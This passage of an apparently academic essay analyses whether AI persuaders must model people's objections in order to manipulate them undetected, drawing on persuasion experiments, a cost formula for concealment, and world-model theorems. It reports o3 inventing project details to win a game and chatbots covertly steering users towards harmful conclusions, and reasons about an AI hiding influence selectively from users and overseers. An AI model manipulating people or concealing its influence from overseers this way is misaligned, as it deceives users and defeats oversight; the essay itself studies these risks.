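These results help the rival view, but not asking what people value is different from not knowing it. People often volunteer such things. In one of the printed conversations about ocean energy, a target remarks that the health of the oceans matters most to her, and o3 immediately rebuilds its case around reefs and kelp. (This was in the revealed condition, so o3 had her survey answers as well.)

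o3 also learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and could guess that most people like healthy seas and jobs for coastal towns. Against the program that kind of guess failed because the researchers had made its values arbitrary. With real people it would often be right. So o3 may have brought along a rough model of what people in general value, which is more than a record of reactions to particular messages and far less than knowledge of what any individual would endorse on reflection.

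In the revealed condition, o3 used information about the target's mind much better than human persuaders did, most clearly when the target was the program. A system like this would gain from any source of information about what a person wants, such as a survey, a purchase history or a few well-placed questions. So even if persuasion does not require knowing people's values, a system trying to persuade them has a reason to learn those values.

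o3 dates from April 2025, and developers have released several generations of stronger models since. Its failure to ask questions is therefore weak evidence about what current models would do, especially as o1-preview overcame the same failure with a change of format. The other half of the result doesn't depend on o3 being the best model available. A system that couldn't find out what a simple program wanted could still talk people round about as often as other people could.

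### Facts in bulk

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. It examined what makes a model persuasive but did not test theory of mind. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy position on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted about something unrelated to politics.

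The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues themselves, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did, 5.6 points further than the winners of an online persuasion tournament and 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public.

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters study the AI that had beaten them. A coaching tool showed them how much each of their past conversations had changed the other person's mind, and what the AI would have written at any point. They practised for eight hours and afterwards made about 54% more checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasiveness rose by one point, a gain that could have been due to chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

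The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters only when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed. The difference was then 0.0 points, with a margin of about 1.7 either way. Without those limits, the AI answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the number of claims explains most of this. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. Slowing the AI lowered people's ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned by about 12 points each. This is good evidence that volume matters, but shorter and slower messages differ in other ways too. People's ratings of enjoyment and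 of how well the AI understood them also fell, the latter by about 7 points.

The human persuaders said that in 71% of their conversations they had relied more on stories, their partner's values, or open questions and careful listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones built on information. Skilled people got no measurable benefit from trying to start from the other person's concerns, at least in 15-minute text conversations with strangers.

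The volume of information can't fully explain persuasion in every setting. In the role-play games, the number of facts a persuader disclosed didn't predict success, and longer messages were associated with slightly less success. But those games contained only nine facts and capped messages at 300 characters, so o3 had little room to overwhelm anyone with information.

Factual persuasion also changed behaviour. In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and professional canvassers each tried to get people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The researchers told the model to explain concretely what donations achieve. The model raised donations by 21 pence per person compared with an unrelated chat, and the canvassers raised them by about 7 pence.

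### Whether it helps to know the individual

If AI persuades people mainly by giving them many facts, tailoring a message to the person should add little, but the evidence conflicts. Matz and colleagues (2024) used generative AI to fit messages to people's psychological profiles and found them significantly more persuasive than untailored messages. In large experiments published in 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalisation had only small effects and that the factual richness of the AI's replies mattered much more. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) compare the two findings in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* and suggest that the difference comes partly from how each team defined and implemented personalisation.

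Knowing the individual probably also helps more when people differ more in what persuades them, because one approach is then less likely to work on everyone. The researchers had varied the program's values at random, so an argument that suited one target would put off the next, and seeing the target's mind raised o3's success from 6% to 65%. People differed less in how they responded on the ten British policy questions. Hackenburg and colleagues divided them by age, politics, personality and the like into 49 overlapping groups, and the AI's lead over human persuaders was significant in 45 of them.

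Tailoring can also help a manipulator avoid disapproval. If the chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained had encouraged every user's worst ideas, not only those of the gullible 2%, most users would have rated it poorly. Knowing the individual may therefore help a manipulator more in avoiding disapproval than in persuading people, and experiments that measure only persuasion would miss this. Even so, a psychological profile helps predict only which message a person will respond to, not what she would say if she learned that someone had profiled her.

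### Manipulative tactics and success

Akbulut and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants formed a view about a public policy, divided money between two investment funds or chose between two made-up food supplements. Some then talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden instruction to argue for one side. The researchers also instructed the model to use particular manipulative tactics with one group, and not to deceive people or invent misinformation with another. A third group read one-sided information cards and talked to nobody.

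The researchers used another language model to look for eight tactics in the policy conversations, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and invented urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when Gemini had instructions to manipulate and in 8.8% when it did not. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how well they strengthened people's views, reversed them or got people to agree to sign a petition, and both did better than the cards on all three.

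On policy questions, Gemini could frighten people and make them feel guilty far less often without becoming noticeably less persuasive. This could help a manipulator, because those tactics are among the ones a target is most likely to notice and resent. A system that dropped whatever earned it bad ratings might therefore accidentally become harder to spot, as the rival view predicts.

The pattern didn't hold everywhere. In the investment task, the version with manipulative instructions was better at strengthening people's existing preferences, but not at reversing them. In the health task, it was better at reversing them. The researchers counted the tactics only in the policy conversations, where they had checked the counting method, so we can't tell from these comparisons which tactics made the difference. They conclude that how often a model uses such tactics does not consistently predict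 whether it succeeds.

People in India also responded significantly differently from people in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. A reaction model built from British conversations could therefore be very inaccurate in predicting how people in India would respond.

### Changed minds and unnoticed influence

All of these studies measure whether people changed their minds or acted as a result, not whether the influence could stay undetected. The experimenters handled much of the concealment themselves, so the persuaders never had to predict what would give them away. Moore and colleagues didn't tell participants until the end whether they were talking to a person or to o3, and Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell people either.

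Hackenburg and colleagues ran the persuaders' claims through an automated fact-checker and asked people whether their partner had lied or made things up. The fact-checker's results and people's answers were almost uncorrelated (0.05). People were also about as likely to feel they had learned a lot from false claims as from true ones. A persuader could mislead these people without knowing what they would object to, because they couldn't tell on their own which claims were false, though it could not have hidden the false claims from the fact-checker.

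o3 did something similar in the third of the games. A target asked how a proposal for ocean energy would strengthen marine ecosystems, and o3 described shielded turbines, artificial reefs and a fund for restoring kelp that would receive 2% of the project's revenue. The game specified only whether each proposal raised or lowered energy production, ocean health and local income, so the details were invented. The target chose o3's proposal. She might well have minded if she had known, but the game recorded only her choice.

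Persuading someone with accurate facts is hardly manipulation, and a persuader who relies on them has few objections to predict. Suppose someone learns that the stranger who changed her mind about a policy was an AI instructed to do so, and that everything it told her was true. She may be annoyed that nobody told her, and still stand by her new opinion because she can check the reasons for it. But nobody checks 37 claims in a quarter of an hour, and a list of true facts can be as selective as the two that win the game for proposal A.

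The changes also mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. People can drift back to an old opinion without feeling wronged, so the fading doesn't show that they would have objected.

Some models made more accurate claims on average than the human persuaders, and others made much less accurate ones. Accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about equal changes in agreement, so falsehoods that someone would resent could change their opinion as much as reasons they would defend.

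## What the need to stay undetected adds

The persuaders in those experiments lost nothing when someone saw through them, and the same can be true outside the laboratory. Klenk borrows a case from the philosopher Moti Gorin in which two colleagues are competing for a promotion, and one of them is a recovering alcoholic. Her rival drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of being drunk, and he does not hide his reasons. She relapses and he gets the job. She knows what he is doing and presumably hates it, but her objection does not hinder him, so he has no need to predict it.

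The newspaper publisher is more exposed, because a subscriber who resents the ticked box can cancel, demand a refund, warn her friends or write to a regulator. Whether the publisher should find out in advance what she would resent depends on how likely she is to discover the trick and how much her resentment could hurt the business.

### When it pays to know what people mind

Four quantities matter for each person whom the publisher influences:

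- *g* is what the publisher gains from the influence, before counting any objections.
- *d* is the chance that the person comes to understand the influence for what it is.
- *o* is the chance that she objects, given that she understands it.
- *c* is what her objection costs the publisher, including the lost sale.

An objection requires her both to understand the influence and to mind it, which has probability *d* × *o*. On average, then, the influence is worth

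*g* − *d·o·c*.

Only *o* requires an objection model, because the publisher can get *g* from its sales figures and *d* depends on what people notice or hear about.

These numbers are invented for illustration. Influence A is the ticked box with its grey line. It brings in 10 per visitor, and 90% of people would object if they understood it. Influence B is a line in large type saying, truthfully, that most readers choose the annual plan. It brings in 8 per visitor. The publisher put it there because people tend to follow the crowd, and only 10% would object to that reason. An objection to either one costs 100.

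A is therefore worth 10 − 90*d* and B is worth 8 − 10*d*, so the two are equal when *d* is 0.025. The table compares a publisher that knows *o* for each influence with one that knows everything else but assumes that everybody objects to every influence.

| Chance that the person understands (*d*) | Worth of A | Worth of B | Informed publisher | Publisher that assumes everyone objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
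| 0.01 | 9.1 | 7.9 | Picks A, earns 9.1 | Picks A, earns 9.1 |
| 0.08 | 2.8 | 7.2 | Picks B, earns 7.2 | Picks A, earns 2.8 |
| 0.2 | −8 | 6 | Picks B, earns 6 | Gives up, earns 0 |
| 0.63 | −46.7 | 1.7 | Picks B, earns 1.7 | Gives up, earns 0 |

The ignorant publisher expects the same objections to A and B, so it never prefers B, which has the smaller gain. At *d* = 0.08 it expects to earn 2 from A but actually earns 2.8, because one person in ten does not object. At *d* = 0.2 it expects to lose 10 on A and 12 on B, so it does neither, although B would have earned it 6.

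Assuming that everyone objects is at least cautious. A publisher that instead guessed that half of people would object to any given thing would still choose A at *d* = 0.15, expecting to earn 2.5, but would lose 3.5.

In this example, knowing *o* has no value when *d* is below 0.025, since both publishers choose A. It is most valuable just past *d* = 0.1, where the ignorant publisher gives up and the informed one still earns about 7. Its value then shrinks to zero at 0.8, where B stops being profitable too. So the rival view, that a record of reactions is enough, is right about influencers who are very unlikely to be found out, because an objection model would gain them nothing.

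The example also gives A and B the same *d*, a simplification that weakens the rival view. People overlook grey text more easily than large type. If *d* were 0.05 for A and 0.5 for B, A would be worth 5.5 and B only 3, and the publisher would do better with A, the influence that more people would resent. *o* also depends on the audience, so a manipulator can lower it by choosing susceptible people or by changing what people object to.

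### What a record of complaints leaves out

A defender of the rival view can reasonably reply that the worth of an influence depends on *d* and *o* only through their product, which is the share of people who end up objecting. The publisher can count those people. If nine in every thousand subscribers complain, the influence costs 0.9 per subscriber, whether few people understood it or few people minded.

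That is correct as long as *d* stays the same. Suppose the publisher runs two other influences, X and Y, which each produce nine complaints per thousand subscribers. For X, 1% of subscribers understand the influence and 90% of those object. For Y, 9% understand it and 10% of those object. If a journalist then writes an article that explains both influences to every subscriber, X will produce 900 objections per thousand and Y will produce 100.

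The AI couldn't have learned about the problem with X from the publisher's records. It could have found out by explaining each influence to a few subscribers and asking what they thought. With rates as far apart as 90% and 10%, a dozen people for each would usually have been enough. Informed objections are reactions people have after learning something, so an objection model can come from the same sort of trial as a reaction model, without insight into what people value. But someone has to be willing to tell people the truth during the trial, and participants who learn about the influence can tell others.

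A large experiment on website design has the same gap. Dark patterns are interfaces whose designers knowingly confuse users, make it hard for them to express what they want, or manipulate them into doing something. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) told a representative sample of Americans that they were now enrolled in an identity theft protection plan, then varied how much they had to do to decline it. People who faced mild dark patterns were more than twice as likely to stay enrolled as the control group, and those who faced aggressive ones were almost four times as likely.

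Only the aggressive patterns provoked a powerful backlash. A firm that looked only at enrolment would use the aggressive version. If it also recorded people's annoyance, it might choose the mild one without needing a theory of what its customers value. This illustrates the rival view. Luguri and Strahilevitz conclude that the case for regulation is especially strong for the mild patterns, since firms can profit from them without angering customers.

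The mild patterns may have caused no backlash because people understood the design and didn't mind, or because they never realised it had affected them. In the formula, either *o* or *d* was small. Less educated people were significantly more susceptible to the mild patterns than well-educated people. This fits the second explanation slightly better, since education probably helps people notice a trick more than it makes them resent one, but the experiment can't settle whether that guess is right. If it is, a firm that chose the mild version because it drew no complaints would be in the same position as the publisher running X.

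### Many people at once

An influence that carries little risk of detection when used on one person can carry a large risk when used on a thousand. Suppose each of 1,000 subscribers has only a 0.1% chance of working out what the ticked box is for, and anyone who does tells all the others. The chance that nobody works it out is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. So each subscriber has about a 63% chance of learning what the box is for, although her chance of working it out alone is still 0.1%.

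The last row of the table shows how this affects the publisher. With one subscriber, A is worth 9.9 and is clearly the better choice. B overtakes it at 26 subscribers. The publisher that assumes everyone objects gives up at 106, although A doesn't actually lose money until there are 118. Even B stops being profitable at about 1,600.

These figures exaggerate the risk of exposure, because most people who see through a sales trick tell nobody, or only a few friends. Readers' chances of spotting a trick also aren't independent. If one careful reader misses it, it is probably subtle, and the next is likely to miss it too. But a larger audience still gives more people the chance to find out, and some of them will be journalists or work for a regulator. A father can pressure his daughter into staying at home with no idea how outsiders would judge him, but someone who wants to influence a whole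 country without trouble has much more reason to know what people would mind.

### Hiding everything, hiding some things and hiding nothing

An AI could avoid objections by hiding all of its influence on people. This seems to require knowing almost nothing about what they value, beyond the fact that they dislike being tricked, but it does require knowing what they notice.

Hiding everything has other drawbacks. The publisher has to show subscribers something to influence them at all, and a rule of total secrecy doesn't help it decide what. It also wastes effort hiding things that people wouldn't have minded. Worse, concealment can make a harmless influence objectionable. Few people would care that the line about other readers' choices is there to sell subscriptions, but more would care if they learned that the publisher had ordered its staff never to admit it. Hiding an influence lowers *d*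 but may raise *o*, so total secrecy suits someone who can keep *d* very low, which gets harder as the audience grows.

A publisher that hides only what people would object to needs an objection model, but perhaps a crude one. It should choose B over A whenever the gap between their objection rates is larger than

(gain from A − gain from B) / (*d·c*).

At *d* = 0.08, this comes to 2/8, or 25 percentage points. The publisher only needs to know that the share of the audience who would object to A is at least 25 points higher than the share who would object to B, not that the shares are 90% and 10%. Most people could guess that after hearing the two influences described. At *d* = 0.2, the relevant gap is 10 points, and at 0.63 it is about 3. To tell a 50% objection rate from a 40% rate reliably, the publisher would have to ask nearly 400 people about each influence, and detecting a gap of 3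 points would take thousands. The publisher therefore has to know what people mind more precisely when they are more likely to find out.

To stay undetected, an AI also has to know what each audience would object to. A subscriber might object to losing money, and a regulator to a pre-ticked box, whether or not anyone lost money. The publisher's own staff might object to something else. An AI system that selectively hid things from its overseers would likewise have to predict their objections, which may be quite different from its users'.

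The publisher could also hide nothing and use only influences that people accept when they know about them. An influence is worth using openly only if *o* is less than *g*/*c*. B narrowly fails, because 10% of people object and the limit is 8%. Suppose influence C, a plain reminder before the trial ends, brings in 5 and 2% of people would resent it. C is worth 3 even if everyone understands it. It is worth more than B once *d* passes 0.375, which takes about 470 subscribers if each has a 0.1% chance of discovering the influence and telling the rest. With 1,000 subscribers, C is worth about 3.7 and B about 1.7.

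Openness may demand the least knowledge of people's objections, even though an open publisher has to stay within what people would accept. It doesn't have to predict what people would say if they understood, because they already do, and it can find their objections in its complaints record. The records of X and Y misled the publisher only because most subscribers never learned what it was doing. So among influencers who worry about objections, those that hide some things and leave others in the open most need a model of hypothetical objections.

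Learning this way has limits. Few people may read the publisher's explanation, and someone who accepts an influence today may regret it next year. The publisher may also have no profitable influence that people would accept once they learned about it, in which case it would lose its whole gain by being open.

### What happens when researchers tell people

Experiments can measure how much of an influence remains after people learn about it, which shows at least part of what an AI would lose if people understood how it was influencing them.

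Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people in the United States ask a chatbot for advice. Each person first rated how true eight statements were, from 0 to 100, and then chose one of the topics where their belief and confidence were lowest. The chatbot, which ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, had instructions to steer them towards a harmful conclusion on that topic without revealing that it had an agenda. For example, it might push someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions.

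The researchers let 250 people chat with no help. For the other 238, a notice after the chatbot's third reply warned that the chatbot could be manipulative and named the kind of pressure in that reply. Labels then marked the replies that used a manipulative tactic. People could open any label to see the manipulative phrase, an explanation of how it might be influencing them, and the hidden aim behind it.

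People who didn't see the disclosures moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim, while those who did moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. Those who saw the disclosures also rated the advice as more biased (5.55 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.30). Their intention to act on the advice fell too, though by less than their opinion of the chatbot's ethics and intentions. In this setting, the chatbot lost most of its influence on people's beliefs when they understood what it was doing, before anyone complained.

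People complained surprisingly little. Of the 1,927 messages the informed group wrote, the researchers classified 40.5% as carrying on with the conversation, 28.4% as arguing with the content of the advice, and only 4.6% as challenging the chatbot's motives. The participants had to send at least seven messages, so they couldn't leave as an annoyed user normally would. Still, the ratings show disapproval that mostly doesn't appear in the messages. A developer who counted protests in the chat logs would probably underestimate how many users minded.

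At the end, the researchers told everyone the chatbot's aim and asked them to rate the advice again. Ratings fell in both groups, and on three of the five questions they fell further among people who had not already known about the manipulation. This comes close to measuring an informed objection, since the same people judged the same advice before and after learning its purpose. The researchers also asked whether the hidden aim was morally wrong, but did not report the answers.

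Before the main experiment, Smith and colleagues tried the interface on 12 people. The chatbot was often so overt that these people saw through it unaided and took less interest in the warnings as a result, so the researchers made it subtler for the main study. The 12 all had or were studying for a university degree, and half of them used AI assistants every day, so they may have been unusually alert. But the chatbot's first instructions were evidently not enough to keep it undetected, and the researchers, not the chatbot, worked out from the interviews that it had to change. They learned what users notice, which is knowledge about *d* in the formula, rather than what users would object to.

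Outsiders seem to find this sort of influence hard to identify. The disclosures came from the chatbot's own plan, in which it recorded its tactic and aim before each reply. When two of the researchers independently labelled 100 replies, they agreed only moderately, and a language model that tried the same job barely agreed with them. Someone reading the transcripts without the plan could suspect manipulation but be unable to convince a colleague. Because the study tested all the parts of the interface together in one session, it also couldn't show which part protected people or how long the protection would last.

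Other studies find that influence still works when it is disclosed. A nudge is a change to how a choice is presented, such as a preselected option, that steers people without forbidding anything. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) combined 117 results from 23 publications that had compared disclosed and undisclosed nudges. Disclosed nudges worked somewhat better at changing behaviour, and disclosure had no effect on the other outcomes.

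Paunov, Vogel and colleagues (2022) had already found, in *Transparent by choice*, that disclosing a website's default in advance made people more likely to go along with it. Some researchers had expected people to retaliate against a default once it was clearly explained. On this evidence, a publisher that explained its preselected box might sell more subscriptions.

Counting on that would be rash. Bruns and colleagues warn that their finding's generalisability is severely limited, because 88% of their results concern defaults and all but two of the studies took place online or in a laboratory. People in a study may also take an explanation as a sign that the researchers are honest and that the default is good for them, but the publisher would have to explain that its box earns more because people overlook it.

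Labels on text written by AI also made little difference in one large test. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some of them that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing. The messages shifted people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of the people who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how much people's views shifted, how accurate they thought the message was or whether they meant to share it.

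*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, reports mixed results from the wider research on such labels. In one experiment, people found arguments significantly less persuasive when the label credited an AI rather than a human. In another, the label lowered people's opinion of the source's competence but not their intention to use or share the advice. Smith and colleagues cite earlier studies in which disclosure backfired because people gave biased advice too much weight after learning of the bias, or felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted.

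These results conflict less than they seem to, because people learned different things. In the chatbot experiment, they learned that something was working against them and how it did so. From an AI label, people learn only that an AI wrote the argument, and many apparently don't mind an AI arguing with them about student athletes. So an objection model has to specify what people have learned as well as which influence they are under. But the experiments also differ in many other ways, including the topic, the length of the contact and how harmful the aim was. A better test would keep the influence the same and vary only what people found out about it.

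### Kant's test of secrecy

In an appendix to *Perpetual Peace* (1795), an essay on how states might end war, Immanuel Kant proposed that an action affecting other people's rights is unjust if the agent couldn't make public the rule he is acting on. He argued that a plan has to stay secret if announcing it would make it fail, and that if the announcement would inevitably turn everyone against the plan, only its injustice could explain such universal opposition. One of his examples is a state that promises to help an ally but means to break the promise if its own survival is at stake. If it said so openly, nobody would form an alliance with it.

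Whether someone who needs secrecy must expect opposition matters more here than whether their plan is unjust. If they must, every manipulator that has to hide would have at least the beginnings of a model of people's objections.

Ordinary cases count against this. A surprise party needs secrecy, though nobody would oppose it. Moore and colleagues didn't tell people whether they were talking to a human or to o3, presumably because knowing might have changed how they behaved, not because they would have refused to take part. Both plans depend on somebody's ignorance, but the planner has to know how people would act if they knew, which is different from knowing what they would object to. Similarly, in another of Kant's own examples, some small states plan to strike a growing neighbour before it can attack them, and he remarks that announcing the plan would only bring the attack sooner. The neighbour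 would certainly oppose the plan, whether it thought it unjust or merely dangerous.

A program can also hide its influence without expecting anyone to object. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one to steer players towards one of two squares, and it placed wins where the players wouldn't see them only because this changed what they chose.

Openness doesn't show that people accept a plan either. Kant says so himself, since anyone with decidedly superior power has no need to conceal his plans. This produces an odd result when he applies the test to rebellion. The people can't announce that they will revolt against a tyrant, but the tyrant can announce that he will execute the ringleaders, so Kant finds the revolt illegitimate and the threat consistent with publicity. In this case, the test may only identify who can safely be open. In the formula, the ruler's *c* is close to zero, like that of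 the man who tempts his colleague to drink.

Kant's second principle is that plans which can succeed only if they are public agree with both justice and politics. If the publisher asked readers for money to save the newspaper from closing, it could hardly hide the purpose of the appeal from them, so it would have no use for predictions of what they would say if they knew.

Even where the need for secrecy comes from expected opposition, it implies very little knowledge of people's objections. Kant thinks anyone can foresee the opposition by reason alone, without studying particular people, because an unjust plan threatens everybody. A publisher needs only about that much knowledge to hide everything. Secrecy that varies with the audience would be better evidence of an objection model. If the publisher explains the ticked box to its investors but keeps it from its subscribers, and no subscriber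 has ever complained, it has probably worked out who would mind. If it tells neither group, it may only be cautious.

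## When competence forces an agent to contain a model of people's responses

Selective secrecy is evidence that an agent models people's objections, but that evidence has to be interpreted. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) supports a firmer inference from what an agent can do to what it must contain. It proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals contains a world model, which predicts how the environment, including people, changes after each possible action. It also proves that an observer can extract this model from the agent's choices alone. If people's objections are among the changes, the agent contains predictions of them. But an undetected manipulator may not be able to achieve such a wide range of goals.

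### Reading predictions off choices

The theorem concerns a simplified environment with a finite number of states and actions. Taking an action in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. Suppose the newspaper has an AI agent that writes to a subscriber, who is either content or objecting. The agent can send a renewal notice or wait. Let *P* be the chance that she objects when it sends the notice while she is content. A full world model consists of all such probabilities.

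The agent pursues whatever goal someone gives it. The simplest goals are to reach a state or take an action, either now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is an ordered sequence of these simple goals, called sub-goals, and its depth is the number of sub-goals. A goal can also allow more than one sequence. In one example from Richens and colleagues, a robot has to clean the kitchen and the living room in either order and then return to its charger, so it can choose between two sequences of depth 3.

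The failure rate δ limits how far the agent may fall short of the best possible agent. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. If δ is 0.2 and the best plan for a goal works half the time, the agent must succeed at least 40% of the time.

The proof uses an either-or goal that works like a bet. The agent's first move, which we can call left or right, commits it to one side. Either way, it must then send the notice 25 times, bringing the subscriber back to contentment in between. To succeed, it must receive at most *k* objections if it chose left and more than *k* if it chose right. The observer offers this bet for *k* = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and notes where the agent switches from right to left.

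The table shows the bets for *P* = 0.1. An agent with δ = 0.2 may take the less likely side only if that side is at least 80% as likely as the other.

| *k* | Chance of at most *k* objections | Chance of more than *k* | What the agent must choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 93% | More than 0 |
| 1 | 27% | 73% | More than 1 |
| 2 | 54% | 46% | Either |
| 3 | 76% | 24% | At most 3 |

The agent therefore switches at 2 or 3. The observer divides that number by 25 and gets an estimate of 8% or 12%, close to the true 10%, although the agent never stated a probability. The bet has a depth of 51 because each of the 25 notices takes two sub-goals, one for sending it to a content subscriber and one for the required outcome, and the button takes one more.

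### How accurate the predictions have to be

Theorem 1 puts a limit on the observer's error. If P̂ is the estimate read off the agent's choices, then

|P̂ − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The limit shrinks as the agent copes with deeper goals or fails less often. With δ = 0.2, it works out as follows:

| True chance of objecting | Largest error at depth 50 | Largest error at depth 1,000 |
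|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.068 | 0.015 |
| 0.01 | 0.022 | 0.005 |
| 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.0016 |

For an objection that one person in ten would raise, competence at depth 50 guarantees a rough prediction, and competence at depth 1,000 a good one. For rarer objections, the error is smaller in absolute terms but larger relative to *P*, the probability of the objection. At *P* = 0.001 and depth 50, the estimate could be off by seven times the true value. Guaranteeing an error of at most half of *P* requires competence to a depth of about 90 when *P* is 0.1, and about 10,000 when it is 0.001.

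In the betting example, suppose an agent assumes that the subscriber never objects, and so always bets on "at most *k*". Over 25 notices, it still counts as competent on every one of these bets unless the true chance of an objection is above about 3%. Other goals could require more precise knowledge of rare objections. An agent with one chance to provoke an objection from either of two subscribers has to know which is more likely to object, even when both chances are small. A manipulator hoping to avoid objections would hardly ever face that task.

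Rare objections matter more to a newspaper with many readers, since an objection rate of 0.1% means 1,000 objections from a million people. If the agent's goals concern the whole readership and it has to handle thousands of readers in a row, that sequence may be long enough that the agent has to predict these rare objections.

Richens and colleagues tested their method on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of experience, then estimated the probabilities from the agents' choices. At depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for the least trained agents to 0.034 for the most trained. The method worked even though every agent failed completely on some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The agents had explicitly learned a world model and used it to plan, so the experiment supports the method of extracting a model but leaves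 open whether an agent built without one would acquire one in practice.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) gives some theory for agents that are competent only on average, which can fail badly at some bets as long as their average shortfall is small. Close bets reveal little about what an agent knows, because an agent that always takes the 45% side of a 45–55 bet gets 82% of the best possible success rate, while one that always takes the 10% side of a 10–90 bet gets only 11%. The guarantee covers the average error over all the environment's transitions, so if only a few of them involve objections, the agent could be badly wrong about those and still have a small average error.

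### Agents that want only the next reaction

In Theorem 2, Richens and colleagues prove that an agent need not contain a world model even if it is perfect at every goal that must come true immediately after its first action. It only has to know which action is most likely to bring about each outcome someone might want. The proof uses an environment in which every action has the same effects. Every pattern of choices is then perfect, whatever the probabilities, so an observer can't use the agent's choices to rule out any value for any one probability.

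This is true of the publisher's testing program. An observer who sees it choose the ticked box can't tell whether the two pages sell to 9% and 3% of visitors or to 90% and 89%. The program stores the counts, but after the testing it could do its job equally well by storing only which page sold better. Similarly, the booking assistant that Williams and colleagues trained did not have to predict what the customer would say on finding that the booking did not exist.

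An agent whose only goal is to avoid an objection at the next step likewise needs to identify the action least likely to cause one. It doesn't need to estimate how likely the objection is or predict what the subscriber will do next month.

Richens and colleagues note that a regulator that always does the same thing can satisfy the conditions of the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970. The theorem therefore doesn't show that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it, though people often read it that way. Nayebi makes a similar observation and adds that such trivial control fails once a goal requires several coordinated steps.

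### Agents that only avoid objections

Staying undetected is usually a longer goal than this. The agent might have to avoid an objection at each of the next *n* steps, which is a goal of depth *n* made entirely of "next" sub-goals. Does being good at such a goal require the agent to contain a model of people's responses?

Competence at long goals requires an agent to know something about how people respond, because small differences in daily risk add up. Suppose the agent can send a gentle notice, which has a 1% chance of causing an objection each day, or a pushy one, which has a 2% chance. Over one day the two are almost equally safe, but over 50 days the gentle notice avoids objections 61% of the time and the pushy one 36%. An agent with δ = 0.2 has to avoid objections at least 80% as often as the gentle notice does, or about 48% of the time, so it can't send only the pushy notice.

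But the agent needs to know only that the gentle notice is safer. It would make the same choice whether the risks were 0.1% and 0.2% or 10% and 20%. A program that happened to always send the gentle notice would do equally well. And if the agent could avoid objections by sending nothing, it might learn to do that.

A wider range of tasks would require more knowledge. Suppose the newspaper sometimes wants the agent to choose between one pushy notice and ten gentle ones, and sometimes between two pushy notices and five gentle ones. To choose well every time, the agent has to know roughly how many gentle notices carry the same risk as one pushy one. It still doesn't need to know how large either risk is, because making both ten times smaller would hardly ever change which option is safer.

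The bets in the proof determine the size of the risk because one side of each bet requires objections. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) makes the bets much simpler by showing that goals with only two alternatives are enough. For example, the agent could choose between provoking an objection with one notice and sending a run of notices without any objection. If *P* is 0.1, a run of 21 is more likely than the objection (10.9% against 10%), but a run of 22 is less likely (9.8%). A perfect agent will therefore switch between 21 and 22, which lets the observer work out *P*. The number of these bets grows only in proportion to the length of the longest run, whereas the number of alternatives inside the original bets grows exponentially.

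Even this small set includes goals that an undetected manipulator would not normally have. A manipulator has good reason to become skilled at avoiding objections over long periods, but no obvious reason to become skilled at causing them on request. Richens and colleagues think many other sets of goals would also be sufficient, and some of these may be closer to what a manipulator does. However, nobody seems to have shown that the goal of avoiding objections would be sufficient by itself.

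Nayebi's general principle is that competence requires an agent to make only the distinctions that its tasks test. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to single transitions in *World Models in Pieces*. They construct goals whose best chance of success depends on a single transition probability, and show that an agent competent at those goals contains a good estimate of that probability, even if it is wrong about other transitions. An agent competent at goals about sales would therefore contain a model of sales, but might have no model of objections.

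Their limit on the error is much tighter than the original one if the agent rarely fails. With *P* = 0.1, δ = 0.01 and a depth of 50, their limit is 0.011 and the original is 0.061. With the same *P*, δ = 0.2 and a depth of 1,000, theirs is looser, at 0.031 compared with 0.015. Their procedure for certifying an agent also takes the true probability as an input, so certifying a manipulator's model of objections would first require measuring how often people object.

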